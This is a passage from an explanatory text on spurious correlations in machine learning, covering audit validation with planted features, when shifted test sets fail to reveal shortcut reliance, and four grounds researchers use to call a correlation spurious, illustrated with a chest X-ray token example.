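To validate the audit, the researchers added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones. They measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

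| Feature | AUC overall | AUC with the footnote mark held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Footnote mark, described as "typographic closure after the punchline" | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Footnote mark, described literally | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| The joke has a clear reveal | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| The joke's point is quotable | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The tests caught both versions of the planted feature and raised no false alarms on 112 features that the audit counts as quality. But they flagged only six of the 68 other features that the audit counts as spurious. The language model classified the remaining 62 by judgement. The tests work well when somebody already suspects the right influence, but most of the classification here depended on the normative step.

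Some of those judgements are debatable. For predicting paper acceptance, the features declared spurious include grammatical errors and unidiomatic English. One could argue that these reflect an author's first language rather than the quality of the research, or that clear writing is part of what makes a paper good. The choice affects the results. When the researchers subtracted the part of the model's score that a linear regression could predict from 43 declared features, the AUC for acceptance fell from 0.78 to 0.65. They warn that this also removes real quality that correlates with a spurious feature, as when longer stories are also better.

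Spangher and colleagues' audit plan specifies a test of whether an association found in one period or source also holds in another. This would be the audit's closest test to definitions based on deployment, but they have not yet run it on their tasks.

### When a shifted test set misses the shortcut

A common way to look for spurious features is to test a model on data from a different place, time or source. This test can fail to detect reliance on a cue, even if the cue is less reliable in the new data. In the earlier noisy example, the apparent shape is right 90% of the time, and the background matched the label 95% of the time in training. The table compares the best model for that training data with one that uses only shape, as the background becomes less reliable. Loss is in bits per label, and lower is better.

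| Background matches the label in the test data | Accuracy, trained on both cues | Accuracy, shape only | Loss, trained on both cues | Loss, shape only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 92% | 92% | 90% | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 85% | 85% | 90% | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 1.14 | 0.47 |

When the background's reliability shifts to 92%, the model that follows the background still scores better on the benchmark. The shape model has higher accuracy only when that reliability falls below 90%, and lower loss only when it falls below about 81%. A benchmark therefore tests for spurious reliance only if the cue's link to the label weakens or reverses enough that using the cue makes predictions worse than ignoring it.

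The relationship between the core features and the label also has to stay the same, or a fall in accuracy could have other causes. The guarantee that Veitch and colleagues prove for invariant predictors similarly requires the causal structure and the frequency of each label to stay fixed, and allows only the non-causal association between the attribute and the label to change. Taking test data from another country or year does not ensure that these conditions hold.

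One sign that a benchmark penalizes some cue is that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on the new data. Lin and colleagues report this pattern for models trained to identify land cover type from satellite measurements of locations outside Africa.

| Model | Accuracy outside Africa | Accuracy in Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.9% | 58.3% |
| Ordinary training with climate data as extra input | 76.6% | 54.8% |
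| Their method, sorting examples by climate | 72.6% | 62.5% |
| Their method, sorting examples by location | 72.2% | 66.1% |

On this benchmark, the ranking of models in Africa is almost the reverse of their ranking elsewhere. If the rankings had agreed, the benchmark would have given little reason to prefer a robust method, because choosing the model that was most accurate on familiar data would have worked just as well. But the reversal doesn't show which cue is responsible for it.

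A test can also be too easy for a particular kind of model. When colour was the core feature in the digit experiment, ordinary training reached 80.1% even though the spurious feature was usually wrong in the test data. The network happened to rely on colour, so its score doesn't show how it would perform if colour were the spurious feature instead.

### Four grounds for calling a correlation spurious

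Observed data can't settle whether a feature is spurious, so researchers have to judge, and they don't all use the same grounds. Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers and counted how many used each of four grounds, with some papers using more than one.

| Ground | Models should use only correlations that | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | hold in unseen data | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
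| Harm | are not socially or ethically harmful | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 (18%) |

Only 12 papers (4%) used a causal definition.

Each ground for calling a correlation spurious leaves something unstated. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation holds in every possible distribution, so requiring unlimited generality would make every correlation spurious. Relevance depends on the label someone chose. In their example, an ImageNet photograph labelled "tench", a kind of fish, shows a person posing with the catch. The person is irrelevant only because the label names the fish. Human-likeness assumes that people perceive things the same way, but some findings about visual perception differ between societies.

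The grounds can also conflict. Bell and Wang discuss a network that was trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals and learned to recognize a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Both the token's position and the prevalence of pneumonia differed between hospitals. If the network serves only these three hospitals, and their habits and patients stay the same, the correlation will hold for new patients and so meet the standard of generalizability. The token still fails on relevance, because it has nothing to do with the lungs, and on human-likeness, because a doctor wouldn't diagnose pneumonia from it. Relying on it could also do harm, because a sick patient at the hospital where pneumonia is least common would be more likely to receive a false negative, even if the token improved the network's average accuracy.

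The formal definitions differ in the same way. Under Tanaka and colleagues' definition, the token is not spurious if the network is used only in these hospitals, because it adds information about the disease in both training and deployment. It is spurious if the network is used in a hospital where the token's position is uninformative. If someone declares the lungs to be the core features and conditions on them, the token is spurious in either case.

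A formal definition is useful because, like an explicit ideal distribution, it shows what such a disagreement is about. If it is about the deployment, the hospitals can say where they intend to use the network. If it is about which features a diagnosis should rest on, doctors are better placed than statisticians to settle it. Once these choices are explicit, other people can calculate what follows from them, as with the director's name and negation, and can find cases where the result is absurd, as with beak length. The impossibility results also depend on formal definitions. Lin and colleagues had to define exactly what a core feature was before they could prove that a training distribution doesn't identify the core features.
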